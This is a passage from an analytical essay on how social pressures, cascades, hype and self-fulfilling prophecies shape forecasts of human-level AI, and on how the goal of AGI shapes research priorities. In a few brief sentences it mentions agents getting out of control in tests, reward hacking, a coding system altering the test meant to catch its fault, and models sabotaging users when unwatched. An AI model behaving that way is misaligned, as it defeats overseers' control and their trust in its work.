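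Commercial pressure may produce forecasts that put AGI too early and understate its risks. A company can tell investors that AGI is three years away and tell legislators that it will be perfectly safe, because doubting the danger doesn't require predicting a later date. Only doubt about whether AGI is possible, or possible soon, makes forecasts later, and Baum expected that kind of doubt mainly from academics.

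### Who is most certain?

*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) argues that the people most confident in a technology are those who are committed to it but one step removed from the work, rather than those closest to it. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist, had written a history of nuclear missile guidance, *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), based on 140 interviews with engineers, officers and defence officials. The engineers who produced the accuracy figures knew what could be wrong with them. People who relied on the missiles and were committed to the programme, but hadn't done the measurements, were the most confident. People committed to a rival technology, such as bombers, also doubted the figures. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the confident users are at the lowest point, which is the trough.

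Myanna Lahsen, who interviewed and observed climate modellers, found this account too simple. Many groups contribute to a climate model, and the same person may build one part and use the rest, so it isn't clear who counts as a producer. She also found that modellers were sometimes worse than some users at seeing their own models' faults. People close to the work may have doubts about it, but they may also become attached to it.

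Public statements are a poor guide to private certainty. In *Wrong, but Useful*, a study of people who model infectious diseases, one modeller said it was "very dangerous" to tell policymakers at the start that you don't believe your model. The modellers worried that officials would ignore good advice if they knew how uncertain it was. A producer who hides such doubts in public would look like one of MacKenzie's confident users.

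No published study appears to have tested the trough on AI, and the available data fit it only loosely. As the trough predicts, heads of frontier developers, who mostly no longer train models themselves, give some of the earliest and firmest dates. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads the Gemini models, was more guarded than Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. But the trough also implies that researchers should be unsure, and many aren't. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, a quarter of them put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%. The theory could still hold if most of these researchers don't count as producers because they don't build frontier models. But Lahsen pointed out that it is hard to say who counts as a producer, and perhaps everyone is an outsider here, since nobody has produced human-level AI yet.

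A forecaster can also expect human-level AI early and still be very unsure of the date. Suppose one person thinks there is a 10% chance of it by 2028, 50% by 2035 and 90% by 2090, while another gives 2060, 2065 and 2070 for the same probabilities. The first person's 50% date is earlier, but they are far less certain, because their 10% and 90% dates are 62 years apart and the second person's are ten. To test the trough, surveyors would have to compare these gaps among people who train frontier models, people who sell them, academics who use them and researchers who prefer other methods. AI Impacts already asks each respondent for three points, so it would mainly need to ask more about where they work.

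### Copying other people's forecasts

People with no financial interest in when human-level AI arrives may still adopt their colleagues' forecasts. Economists call a run of such copying an information cascade, in which even sensible people can follow earlier opinions and ignore their own evidence.

Suppose a group has to decide whether human-level AI will arrive before 2040. Both answers start equally likely. Each person has one private piece of evidence, which points to the right answer 60% of the time. They announce their answers one at a time, and everyone hears the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them. Anyone who finds the two answers equally likely follows their own evidence.

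1. The first person has nothing else to go on and follows her own evidence.
2. If the second person's evidence agrees with her answer, he repeats it. If it disagrees, the two cancel out, so he follows his own. Either way, his answer reveals his evidence.
3. If the first two answers agree, the third person should repeat them even if her own evidence points the other way, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one.
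4. The fourth person knows that the third would have said the same thing regardless, so he learns nothing from her answer. He is in the same position as she was and copies too, as does everyone after him.
5. If the first two answers disagree, they cancel out and the third person starts afresh.

The first two people are both right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and both wrong with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. They disagree the remaining 48% of the time, and then the next pair faces the same odds. The chance that the group ends in a wrong cascade is therefore

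0.16 + 0.48 × 0.16 + 0.48² × 0.16 + … = 0.16 ÷ (1 − 0.48) = 0.16 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 31%

After ten people, the chance that nobody has started copying is 0.48⁵, or about 2.5%. However many people join in, the group settles on the right answer 69% of the time, only slightly better than one person alone. If 101 people with the same evidence voted secretly, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

A cascade can bias forecasts in either direction because it amplifies whichever answer gets ahead. It could have made late dates respectable in 2015 and early ones respectable today. It is also fragile, because it rests on only a couple of pieces of evidence and a striking public event can overturn it. Researchers' dates moved 13 years earlier between the surveys before and after ChatGPT's release. A broken cascade could explain that shift, but so could thousands of people independently learning something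 new.

Real forecasters can avoid a cascade more easily than the people in the example because they can publish probabilities and reasons instead of a yes or no, which lets others see how strong their evidence is. The wide disagreement among researchers also suggests that no single cascade has spread through the whole field. Smaller ones may still occur inside a company or an online forum, where people hear mostly from each other.

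### How many opinions are there in a survey?

Shared opinions also make a large survey less informative than it looks. If *n* people make errors that are equally large on average, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *ρ*, their average is only as accurate as the average of this many independent answers:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

The AI Impacts survey of December 2024 had 1,580 respondents. If the correlation between their errors is 0.1, they are equivalent to 1,580 ÷ (1 + 1,579 × 0.1) = 1,580 ÷ 158.9, or about 10, independent respondents. The 0.1 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the correlation. The table shows how the result changes with the correlation. Its last column assumes, also for illustration, that a typical respondent's error is 30 years.

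| Correlation between errors | Effective number of answers | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,580 | 0.8 years |
| 0.01 | 94 | 3 years |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 21 years |

More respondents would hardly help, because with a correlation of 0.1 the effective number of independent answers never exceeds 10, even if every researcher in the world replies. The surveyors also can't detect the correlation from the spread of the answers. If everyone read the same wrong article and moved their date ten years earlier, the spread would stay the same.

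Errors can be correlated without any copying or social pressure. Researchers read the same papers and see the same benchmark scores, so an unexpected development will make most of their forecasts wrong at once. The formula shows how far to trust the average forecast, but not whether it is too early or too late.

### Is the net direction known?

Nobody knows whether these pressures make forecasts of human-level AI too early or too late overall. The direction probably differs between groups. Founders seeking investment have strong reasons to give early dates, while academics who lived through an AI winter may give later ones. Estimating the net effect would require knowing how strong each pressure is and how many people feel it.

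Past errors don't show which social pressures bias the forecasts, or in which direction, because even an unbiased forecaster can be badly wrong. Simon's forecasts in the 1950s and 1960s gave dates that were decades too early, while recent forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly given dates that were too late. Researchers wanted funding in both periods. The errors changed direction because the technology developed more slowly than Simon expected and faster than most recent forecasters expected.

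The most useful data would come from the same people answering under different conditions, since they would have the same evidence. A surveyor could ask researchers when they expect human-level AI and tell a random half that their answer will appear beside their name and employer. If the median was 2038 for the named answers and 2043 for the anonymous ones, publicity would be making the stated dates about five years earlier. The experiment would show only how pressure affects what people say, and testing whether it affects what they believe would require following them for years as they change jobs or win and lose grants.

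Companies' internal documents would help measure how much commercial pressures bias their forecasts. If a company tells investors to expect AGI in three years while planning internally for ten, the difference is a fairly direct measure of exaggeration. Outsiders would probably need a court or regulator to make the company disclose those plans.

To measure copying, surveyors could show half of their respondents the previous survey's headline date before asking for their own forecasts. They could also check how often respondents missed in the same direction on milestones that AI has already reached, to estimate how correlated their errors are. AI Impacts has asked about dozens of milestones since 2016, so some of these data already exist.

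## Can a forecast of human-level AI help to make itself true?

A healthy bank can fail because people expect it to. If enough customers hear that it is in trouble, they withdraw their money and the bank runs out of cash. Robert Merton used this example in 1948 to explain what he called a self-fulfilling prophecy. A forecast of human-level AI could work in a similar way, if investors who believe it pay for the research that makes it come true. Unlike the prediction of a bank's failure, however, this forecast could prove wrong even if enough people believed it and acted on it, because researchers might not work out how to build human-level AI.

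A forecast can also be self-defeating, meaning that it becomes less likely to come true because people act on it. A radio warning about a traffic jam may send so many drivers another way that the jam never forms.

### How a promise becomes a requirement

Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, writes that the sociology of expectations took shape in the 1990s. In *Promising technology*, a thesis supervised by Arie Rip, one of the field's pioneers, Van Lente (1993) argued that people convert promises about a technology into requirements. Audétat also credits Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, with helping to develop the idea that promises are *performative*, meaning that they change what people do as well as describe what might happen.

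The process usually starts with several possible solutions to a problem. Researchers promise that theirs is the best, and if funders believe them, they get money and time to work before anyone demands results. Later they have to show results, so they turn the promise into targets. Suppliers and regulators plan around the targets, and funders pay for the next round because so much now depends on it. Eventually the technology seems necessary, partly because nobody has paid to develop the alternatives.

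In *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, Joly gives the example of genetically modified crops. In the 1980s, their promoters claimed they would solve world hunger, and molecular biologists described conventional plant breeding as an old technology with no potential left. Agricultural research then became committed to genetic modification at the expense of methods based on ecology. Joly adds that after such a commitment, nobody can be sure whether the neglected methods would have been better.

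Talk alone doesn't make a forecast come true. Joly calls rhetoric "necessary but not sufficient" and says that a promise needs support from specialists to survive criticism. Hirsch-Kreinsen (2023) argues in *Artificial intelligence* that people will dismiss a promise as a pipe dream unless they can see how it connects to current research. According to Brown and Michael (2003) in *A Sociology of Expectations*, expectations matter most before a product reaches the market, when nobody can yet show that it is useful but somebody has to keep paying for it. Human-level AI is still at that stage, although the companies trying to build it already sell other products.

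The theory is better at describing what happened than at predicting it. In the usual cycle, researchers who deliver convincing results get more funding and the others lose theirs. Audétat admits that some projects deliver results and lose their funding anyway, because they threaten powerful interests or don't appeal to venture capitalists, while others stay funded despite repeatedly missing their targets. He suggests that a promise's popularity in the media explains some of these exceptions.

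### Moore's law

Moore's law is the standard example of a self-fulfilling forecast about technology. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip company Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chips had doubled roughly every year since 1959. Sixteen yearly doublings from one transistor in 1959 would give 2¹⁶ = 65,536 components in 1975, and Moore predicted 65,000 by then.

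Moore's argument was about cost. A silicon wafer costs about the same to make however many components engineers put on it, so adding more makes each one cheaper. Beyond a certain number of components per chip, defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. Moore expected better manufacturing to keep raising that number.

In 1975 Moore changed his forecast to a doubling about every two years. Mollick (2006), who interviewed him for a history of the law, quotes him as saying that he didn't think anybody was planning their business around it at the time. Companies did so later, and IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* explains that they needed to because many separate organisations contribute to a new generation of chips without fully knowing what the others are doing. A company that makes equipment for etching circuits has to start work years before chipmakers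 order it. If both expect a doubling in two years, the equipment and the designs that need it will be ready together. If the equipment maker expects slower progress, the chipmakers will have to wait. The industry eventually wrote the expected pace into a shared roadmap.

Moore himself came to think that his law "almost drove" the industry, as van Gerven quotes him in *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore’s Law* also calls the law a self-fulfilling prophecy. It attributes the law's success to engineers' hard work and market incentives, and denies that it was inevitable.

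Tuomi disagrees in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, arguing that the law was never accurate and didn't drive anything, and that chips improved because of the industry's unusual economic conditions. He shows that Moore handled the numbers loosely in 1975. Moore calculated that chips had become 20 times larger since 1959 and components 32 times denser, which together allow 640 components. To reach about 64,000, he attributed the missing factor of 100 to clever design. But the newest chip on his graph stored only 16,384 bits, and by Moore's count for 1977 and 1978, most of Intel's chips were ten to a thousand times less complex than the law's limit.

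Mollick found similar problems. Moore left the years from 1965 to 1968 off his graph because few products then came close to the limit, and popular articles later presented the trend as unbroken. People also kept revising the law to fit what had happened, so its apparent accuracy in the early years isn't evidence that it caused anything. But Mollick found that the density of memory chips doubled about every 26 months from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. He thinks foreign competition was critical to keeping up that pace. Tuomi's objection is therefore strongest for the first decade or so, before companies planned around the law.

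Progress in chips also depended on the physical properties of the materials. In 1975 Moore expected a new kind of memory, the charge-coupled device, to use almost all of the space on a chip, but it failed as a memory technology because natural background radiation disturbed it. Engineers expected photolithography, the use of light to print circuits on silicon, to reach its limits by the mid-1980s. Some firms spent heavily on replacements, but photolithography kept improving for decades. If expectations alone had controlled progress, charge-coupled memory would have succeeded and photolithography would have been abandoned. A shared target probably helped companies time their investments, but it can't explain why it was physically possible to keep improving silicon chips for so long.

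### From a forecast to a data centre

In AI, a forecast could help to fulfill itself by attracting money. A company forecasts human-level AI within a few years, and investors who believe it fund the company. The company hires researchers and buys computing power to train a larger model. The model gets better benchmark scores, so the forecast becomes more credible and the company can raise more money.

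Some evidence supports each step. Many of the British AI specialists Galanos interviewed admitted that they often have to exaggerate slightly to convince investors and secure funds, and some tailored their research proposals to whatever the government wanted to support. Extra computing power reliably improves benchmark scores. After ChatGPT came out, researchers predicted much earlier dates for human-level AI, which suggests that impressive systems strengthen forecasts.

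Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results. At the end of September 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March.

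It is harder to establish how much of this money depends on forecasts of human-level AI. Some executives make the connection themselves. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would invest hundreds of billions of dollars in computing power to build superintelligence. OpenAI's old contract with Microsoft also defined AGI, so at least one large investor had to take the possibility seriously. But data centres also run search engines, advertising systems and business software, and customers were paying OpenAI and Anthropic at a combined rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026. A company could build much of the same capacity just to serve these customers, even if its directors thought human-level AI was impossible.

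### How much can belief achieve?

A simple model shows when a forecast can make itself true. Suppose that reaching human-level AI takes *E* units of effort and that the field puts in *s* units a year:

time needed = *E* ÷ *s*

Suppose the field now spends 5 units a year. Someone forecasts human-level AI in ten years, and everyone who hears the forecast believes it and doubles their spending. Whether the forecast comes true still depends on how hard the problem is.

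| Effort needed | At 5 units a year | At 10 units a year | What happens to the ten-year forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 years | 5 years | Too late, because people believed it |
| 100 | 20 years | 10 years | Comes true, because people believed it |
| 400 | 80 years | 40 years | Fails, but the work goes twice as fast |

If everyone had ignored the forecast in the 100-unit case, it would have been wrong by ten years. In the 400-unit case, a forecaster could make a ten-year date come true only by getting people to spend eight times as much as before. So a forecast can make itself true only if the money it attracts is enough to reach the goal, and nobody knows *E*, the total number of units required, for human-level AI.

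In practice, doubling research spending rarely doubles the rate of progress, because good researchers are scarce and some experiments can't start until others have finished. If progress rises only with the square root of spending, doubling the budget makes the work about 1.4 times as fast. The 100-unit goal then takes about 14 years, and the forecast fails unless spending quadruples.

Forecasts also matter less if they motivate only a small part of the spending. Suppose the field spends 10 units a year, one of which depends on forecasts of human-level AI. Without the forecasts, a goal that requires 100 units would take about eleven years instead of ten.

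A failed forecast can even delay human-level AI. Suppose the goal requires 400 units of spending, and the forecast leads funders to double their spending from 5 units a year to 10 for ten years, supplying the first 100. If disappointed funders then return to 5 units a year, the remaining 300 take another 60 years. The total is 70 years, compared with 80 without the forecast. But if they cut spending to 2.5 units a year, as they might in an AI winter, the remainder takes 120 years and the total is 130. In this example, the forecast delays the goal if later spending falls below about 4.3 units a year.

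Germany's experience in the 1980s was closer to the milder outcome. Hirsch-Kreinsen describes how companies and the government became interested in AI after the American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum lectured there on the commercial potential of expert systems in 1980. Japan's Fifth Generation project added to the urgency. Expert systems disappointed the companies, which cut their research budgets dramatically. But a leading German AI scientist wrote in 1994 that the boom had left behind a research structure unequalled elsewhere in Europe. German researchers also returned to neural networks in the 1990s.

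### Deep hype

Ordinary hype has to produce results fairly soon or people lose interest. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI attracts a more durable kind, which he calls deep hype. Its promoters promise to transform civilisation at some vague point in the future, so nobody can check the promise now, and they can keep drawing money and attention for much longer.

He argues that uncertainty helps the promoters. People disagree about what AGI is, what it will be used for, when it will arrive and how much it will be worth, so investors with different hopes can back the same company. Vague promises are also easier to defend after a failure. If a new insulin product doesn't work, its makers can't easily claim it was meant for something else, whereas the promoters of a general technology can rename it or find another use for it.

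Belsunces Gonçalves uses the term *sociotechnical fictions* for imagined technologies that people take seriously because they come from engineers and scientists instead of novelists. He considers AGI the largest of these today. Such fictions can still come true, since he says they help to create new technologies. He gives venture capitalists a central role, because they make money by betting on companies that might grow enormously, often before those companies have a profitable product. He also argues that deep hype serves a political programme, because people who believe that private companies are about to decide humanity's future may come to see regulation as obsolete.

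This is a plausible explanation of how AGI companies could raise money for years without producing AGI. But the paper is theoretical and relies on statements and documents from leaders in AGI, which are evidence of what they promised but not that investors paid because of it. Much of the description would also fit a technology that eventually worked, since its early promoters would have been vague about dates and uses too.

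AI companies also make promises that people can check much sooner. They release new models every few months, and customers quickly find out whether these are better than the old ones. If models stopped improving for several years and investors kept investing, that would be good evidence for deep hype. If they stopped investing, that would suggest they had been basing their decisions on results all along.

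### Trends that people plan around

AI researchers can expect rapid progress by extrapolating from past results, without believing a grand promise. Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, suggests that benchmark culture encourages this habit. Researchers see the best score rise a little at a time and come to expect similar improvements next year. When scores approach the maximum, somebody designs a harder benchmark and the steady improvement resumes. Campolo calls this view of the future paradoxically conservative because it assumes that present patterns will continue.

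The work may reinforce the habit. Campolo quotes the linguist Mark Liberman, who recalled that researchers at first resented their funders' tests but were soon testing themselves as often as they could. Liberman compared this to gambling and called it "addictive".

Campolo presents his ideas as hypotheses and doesn't measure what researchers expect. The forecasting record gives these ideas mixed support. If benchmark culture had taught everyone to extend the trend, forecasters should have predicted recent scores more accurately, but they badly underestimated them. Todd, for instance, assumed progress would slow. Perhaps researchers expect steady progress in general but hesitate to write down the number that a steady trend implies.

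People now extend the trend in METR's chart of time horizons more often than any other. The chart plots the length of the tasks each new model can do against the model's release date. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR calculated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that, if the trend holds, AI systems could in 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks.

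Such a forecast depends heavily on which part of the line one extends. Going from 16-hour tasks to 160-hour tasks, about a month of full-time work, takes log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 doublings, or about ten months at 89 days per doubling and about 21 months at 196 days. This entire extrapolation also lies above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR warned in May 2026 that measurements with its current tasks are unreliable.

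The chart could become self-fulfilling the way Moore's law did if companies used it to decide how much computing power to order or when to launch products. But METR doesn't coordinate the companies whose models it tests, and a company doesn't need its rivals to keep to the same schedule the way a chipmaker needs its suppliers to. A more likely problem is that developers will train their models on the kind of tasks METR uses. The time horizon would then rise faster than the models' usefulness in ordinary jobs, and the trend would look more reliable than it was.

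### When a forecast makes people hold back

An optimistic forecast can slow a technology down even if it alarms no one. *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games* examines this in two areas of nanotechnology: electronics made from organic materials, and tiny carriers that deliver drugs in the body. The promises helped persuade policymakers, but they were so open-ended that companies couldn't tell what customers would want, so each had reason to wait for others to invest first. Something similar could happen in AI if businesses put off adapting today's models to their work because they expected next year's to need no adapting. That would slow the spread of AI more than its development, since frontier developers don't have to wait for those businesses to decide.

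Alarm can lead more directly to calls for restraint. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* made one in July 2026, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, followed on 12 September with the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry, and he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress between companies, and cooperating internationally.

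Anthropic committed itself to the outside evaluators straight away. Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised that OpenAI would do the same, but Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord can't be enforced in court, and a company could keep all these promises of supervision without slowing its training. OpenAI did pause some of its training in August and September, but this was after its agents had got out of control in tests, so the pauses aren't good evidence that forecasts cause restraint. OpenAI was also still trying to raise money.

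If restraint takes hold, it will make forecasters hard to judge. Suppose human-level AI needs 100 units of effort and the field puts in 10 a year. A forecaster correctly says it will take ten years. Two years later, alarmed governments force the companies to halve their effort. The remaining 80 units now take 16 years, so human-level AI arrives after 18. The forecaster appears to have been eight years off, although she was right about the technology and may have caused the delay herself.

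But warnings can also make people hurry. Audétat tells how the physicist Leo Szilard read *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells's 1914 novel about a war fought with atomic bombs. The novel encouraged Szilard to continue his work and to warn that somebody had to build such a bomb before the Nazis did. An AI company that fears a rival might reason in the same way, so a forecast meant as a warning could bring human-level AI sooner.

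### Did the forecast cause progress or foresee it?

A forecast that causes progress can leave the same record as one that only predicts it. In both cases, someone makes a prediction, the work gets funded and the technology succeeds. Wells's novel may have influenced Szilard, but chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in 1938 without relying on Wells's prediction. Their discovery would have made the bomb a serious prospect even if Szilard had never read Wells.

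To separate the two in AI, one could look for money that arrived for reasons unrelated to technical progress, such as the American funding that followed the scare over Japan's Fifth Generation project. If the groups that received it advanced faster than similar groups that didn't, a mistaken forecast would have caused real progress. Historians would have to check that the funders hadn't picked groups that would have done well anyway.

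Chip shortages could also help test whether spending leads to progress. Suppose two companies use similar forecasts to raise the same amount of money, but one has to wait a year for its chips. If its models keep up with its rival's, the extra computing power wasn't responsible for the rival's progress. If they fall behind and then catch up once the chips arrive, it probably was. Neither result would show whether investors had paid because of the forecasts.

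To find out whether a forecast of human-level AI led investors to fund a company, one would need their own calculations. An investment fund that values an AI company usually has a spreadsheet of expected revenues. An outsider with access could remove human-level AI from it and recalculate the company's value. If the company was still worth nearly as much, the forecast had little to do with the investment. Funds rarely publish such documents, though some may come out in lawsuits or when companies sell shares to the public.

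Forecasters could use smaller goals to test directly whether a forecast helps to make itself true. They could choose 100 unsolved problems of similar difficulty, predict when AI will solve each one, publish a random half of the predictions and keep the rest secret. If AI solved the problems with published predictions sooner than the others, publication would have helped, presumably by persuading people to work on those problems. Nobody could run this experiment on human-level AI, because it can arrive for the first time only once and forecasts of it are already public.

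## What does the aim of human-level AI do to research priorities?

Aiming for human-level AI can change what researchers study even if nobody ever builds it. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the change is for the worse. The 16 co-authors, some of whom work at Google and Hugging Face, describe six traps that make it harder for a field to choose good goals, and think that talk of AGI aggravates all of them:

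- *Illusion of consensus*: people use the same word and assume they share a goal, although they mean different things by it.
- *Supercharging bad science*: vague concepts such as intelligence lead to experiments that couldn't prove anybody wrong.
- *Presuming value-neutrality*: researchers treat a goal as purely technical when choosing it involves political and ethical judgements.
- *Goal lottery*: researchers adopt a goal because of luck or incentives, without good scientific or social reasons for it.
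- *Generality debt*: developers use a tool's flexibility as an excuse to put off deciding what it is for.
- *Normalized exclusion*: the people who set the goals leave out communities and disciplines that could have improved them.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to state their goals much more specifically and to pursue many goals in many ways. They also want more people to help choose those goals, including users, data labellers and experts from other disciplines. Funders could, for instance, spread computing power over a range of projects instead of putting most of it into AGI.

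The traps are real problems, but the paper gives less support for the claim that AGI makes them worse. Researchers chased benchmark records for decades before many of them talked about AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that a good enough definition of AGI might avoid the traps. They would still drop AGI because they think the word carries too much hype for a better definition to help, and because its supporters usually want a single goal for the whole field. If the field must have a common goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting people, which few would object to but which is no more specific than AGI.

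### The case for a distant goal

A shared goal can coordinate people who depend on each other, as the chip industry's roadmap did. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that strong agreement may be crucial in some cases, such as the climate crisis. AI research groups need a common target less than chipmakers do, but agreement may matter more for safety, since one company's precautions achieve little if its rivals take none.

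A distant goal can also attract money for useful work along the way. DeepMind set out to build AGI and produced the protein-structure prediction system that earned its researchers a Nobel Prize. But it did so by working on one well-defined problem, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend.

The best argument for thinking about human-level AI early is that it gives people time to prepare for its dangers. If good safety methods take 15 years to develop, researchers who wait until human-level AI is five years away will finish ten years late. Some early work has already proved useful. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned philosophers' worries about superintelligence into five technical problems. One of these, reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without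 doing what its designers wanted, now happens in ordinary AI products.

But people can also prepare for the wrong technology. Somebody who spent the 1980s making expert systems safe would have learned little about neural networks. Early work is more likely to be useful when it deals with problems that many kinds of AI would share.

### Who gains from talk of AGI?

The AI Now Institute, an American policy group critical of large technology companies, objects to AGI on political grounds. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a technology that might solve everything can seem to justify any harm. It cites Eric Schmidt, who played down the climate harm from data centres by saying that people were not organised to solve climate change anyway. The institute also argues that talk of AGI keeps investors paying for ever larger models and gives governments an excuse not to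 regulate the AI already in use. People who know a workplace well, such as nurses, then have less say over how AI enters it.

AI Now makes a similar complaint about warnings of human extinction. It says these warnings portray flawed systems as all-powerful, encourage an arms race with China, and so help the companies the warnings are meant to restrain.

Much of this concerns who benefits from a belief rather than whether it is true. As evidence against AGI coming soon, AI Now also cites the AAAI survey, in which 84% of respondents said that neural networks alone are insufficient for it. But researchers have recently tended to underestimate AI, which makes their doubts weaker evidence. A system can also be both flawed and dangerous. Many of those who warn about extinction have called for a pause in AI development, which would make no sense if they thought AGI was inevitable.

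The institute's point about nurses is more convincing. Even if human-level AI is five years away, hospitals are choosing software now, and an AI engineer's forecast can't replace knowledge of how a ward works.

### What did papers value before the AGI boom?

If the pursuit of AGI narrowed the field's priorities, they should have been broader before so many companies adopted it as a goal. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) examined the 100 most-cited papers from the NeurIPS and ICML conferences of 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, which predate that change. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, more than 3,500 sentences in all, and recorded which qualities each sentence presented as desirable. They began with seven ethical principles and user rights, and added other values as they found them.

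Performance was the most common value, appearing in 96% of the 100 papers. It was followed by generalization (89%), building on past work (88%), quantitative evidence (85%), efficiency (84%) and novelty (77%). No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Most papers (68%) didn't mention any need in society that the work might serve, and only 4% rigorously explained how it would serve one. One paper discussed possible harms and one other mentioned them.

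These figures depend partly on judgement. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) reports that an earlier version of the study put performance at 87%. Pairs of annotators agreed 87% of the time, but most of the values were absent from most of the papers, which makes agreement easy. A stricter statistic, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.45. The finding that the papers almost never mention harm is not open to this doubt.

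Researchers may care about things they leave out of a short technical paper, and Birhane and colleagues did not compare their sample with chemistry or physics papers. They also argue that researchers apply the values they favour in ways that concentrate power. This is harder to establish by counting sentences, and one of those values, efficiency, could just as well help groups with few computers.

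A much larger study, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025), used word lists to look for ten values in 226,600 abstracts published from 2013 to 2022. Papers on computer vision emphasised performance, generalizability and novelty. Across AI, mentions of seven of the ten values increased over the decade. The percentages aren't comparable with the earlier ones, and Birhane and colleagues had warned that keyword searches miss subtly expressed values. Still, both studies found that papers already strongly emphasised performance years before ChatGPT was released. The pursuit of AGI may have reinforced this emphasis but can't have created it.

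### Goals without an answer key

To score a benchmark, researchers need to know the correct answers. In *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, a 2026 ICML paper, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and ten co-authors argue that safety research has no ready-made answers. Whether a photograph shows a bird doesn't depend on who marks the test, but judging whether a system is safe, interpretable or aligned with human values requires standards that people have to agree on and still dispute.

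Fairness is the clearest example. A program might predict which prisoners will reoffend after release. Suppose 50 of the 100 prisoners in group A will reoffend, and 20 of the 100 in group B. In both groups, the program flags 80% of the people who will reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend.

- In group A, it flags 50 people, and 10 of them won't reoffend. It has wrongly flagged 10 of the 50 people who won't, or 20%.
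- In group B, it flags 20 people, and 4 of them won't reoffend. It has wrongly flagged 4 of the 80 people who won't, or 5%.

The program is equally accurate for both groups on two reasonable measures, yet people who won't reoffend are four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in group A. Better engineering wouldn't remove the conflict unless it made the program perfect, because the three measures are tied together:

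wrongly flagged share = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) ÷ *v* × *s*

Here *p* is the share of the group who will reoffend, *v* is the share of flagged people who will reoffend, and *s* is the share of reoffenders whom the program flags. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that if *p* differs between the groups but *v* and *s* don't, the wrongly flagged share must differ too. A benchmark can measure all three quantities, but people have to decide which of them should be equal across groups.

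Other safety problems have correct answers. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after researchers add artificial fog, so they can use an ordinary benchmark to test whether a vision system copes with bad conditions. They can also check whether a coding system fixed a fault or merely altered the test meant to detect it. The question of whether a model would sabotage its users when nobody is watching also has a correct answer, though it is hard to find. *Position* tends to treat such hidden facts like questions of value, but finding them requires better tests rather than more deliberation.

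Many existing safety tests mix the two. Developers measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, and a model that refused everything would get a perfect score unless they also included harmless requests. But a stranger who asks how much of a painkiller is fatal could be a nurse or could be suicidal, so whoever writes the answer key has to decide which risk matters more.

Lotfi and colleagues accept that such tests are progress and want more of them. They object to using scores to decide which research survives before anyone has shown that the scores track safety. They propose that conferences accept the papers that rank best on each of several standards, such as novelty and benchmark performance. Unfashionable ideas might then survive long enough to be useful. The mathematics behind backpropagation, for instance, first appeared in a 1970 Finnish master's thesis about rounding errors.

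They think the field will lose only some efficiency if they are wrong, which may be too optimistic. If human-level AI is close, imperfect tests may be the best available way to catch dangerous behaviour, and neglecting them could lead to harm.

### The AI safety community

People worried about losing control of machines long before deep learning. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people. A community formed around the problem in the early 2000s, drawing on the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Many of its members are effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. Some are longtermists, who give great weight to people who may live far in the future.

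In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied how the AI safety community recruits people and produces knowledge, and concluded that community-building and research reinforce each other. A student might join a reading group, take career advice from the same network, get a job at an AI company and then read the network's papers on how to make the company's models safer.

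Deep learning researchers in general also share forums, prizes, employers and heroes, so such ties are no more reason to doubt the safety community's warnings than to doubt the optimists' forecasts.

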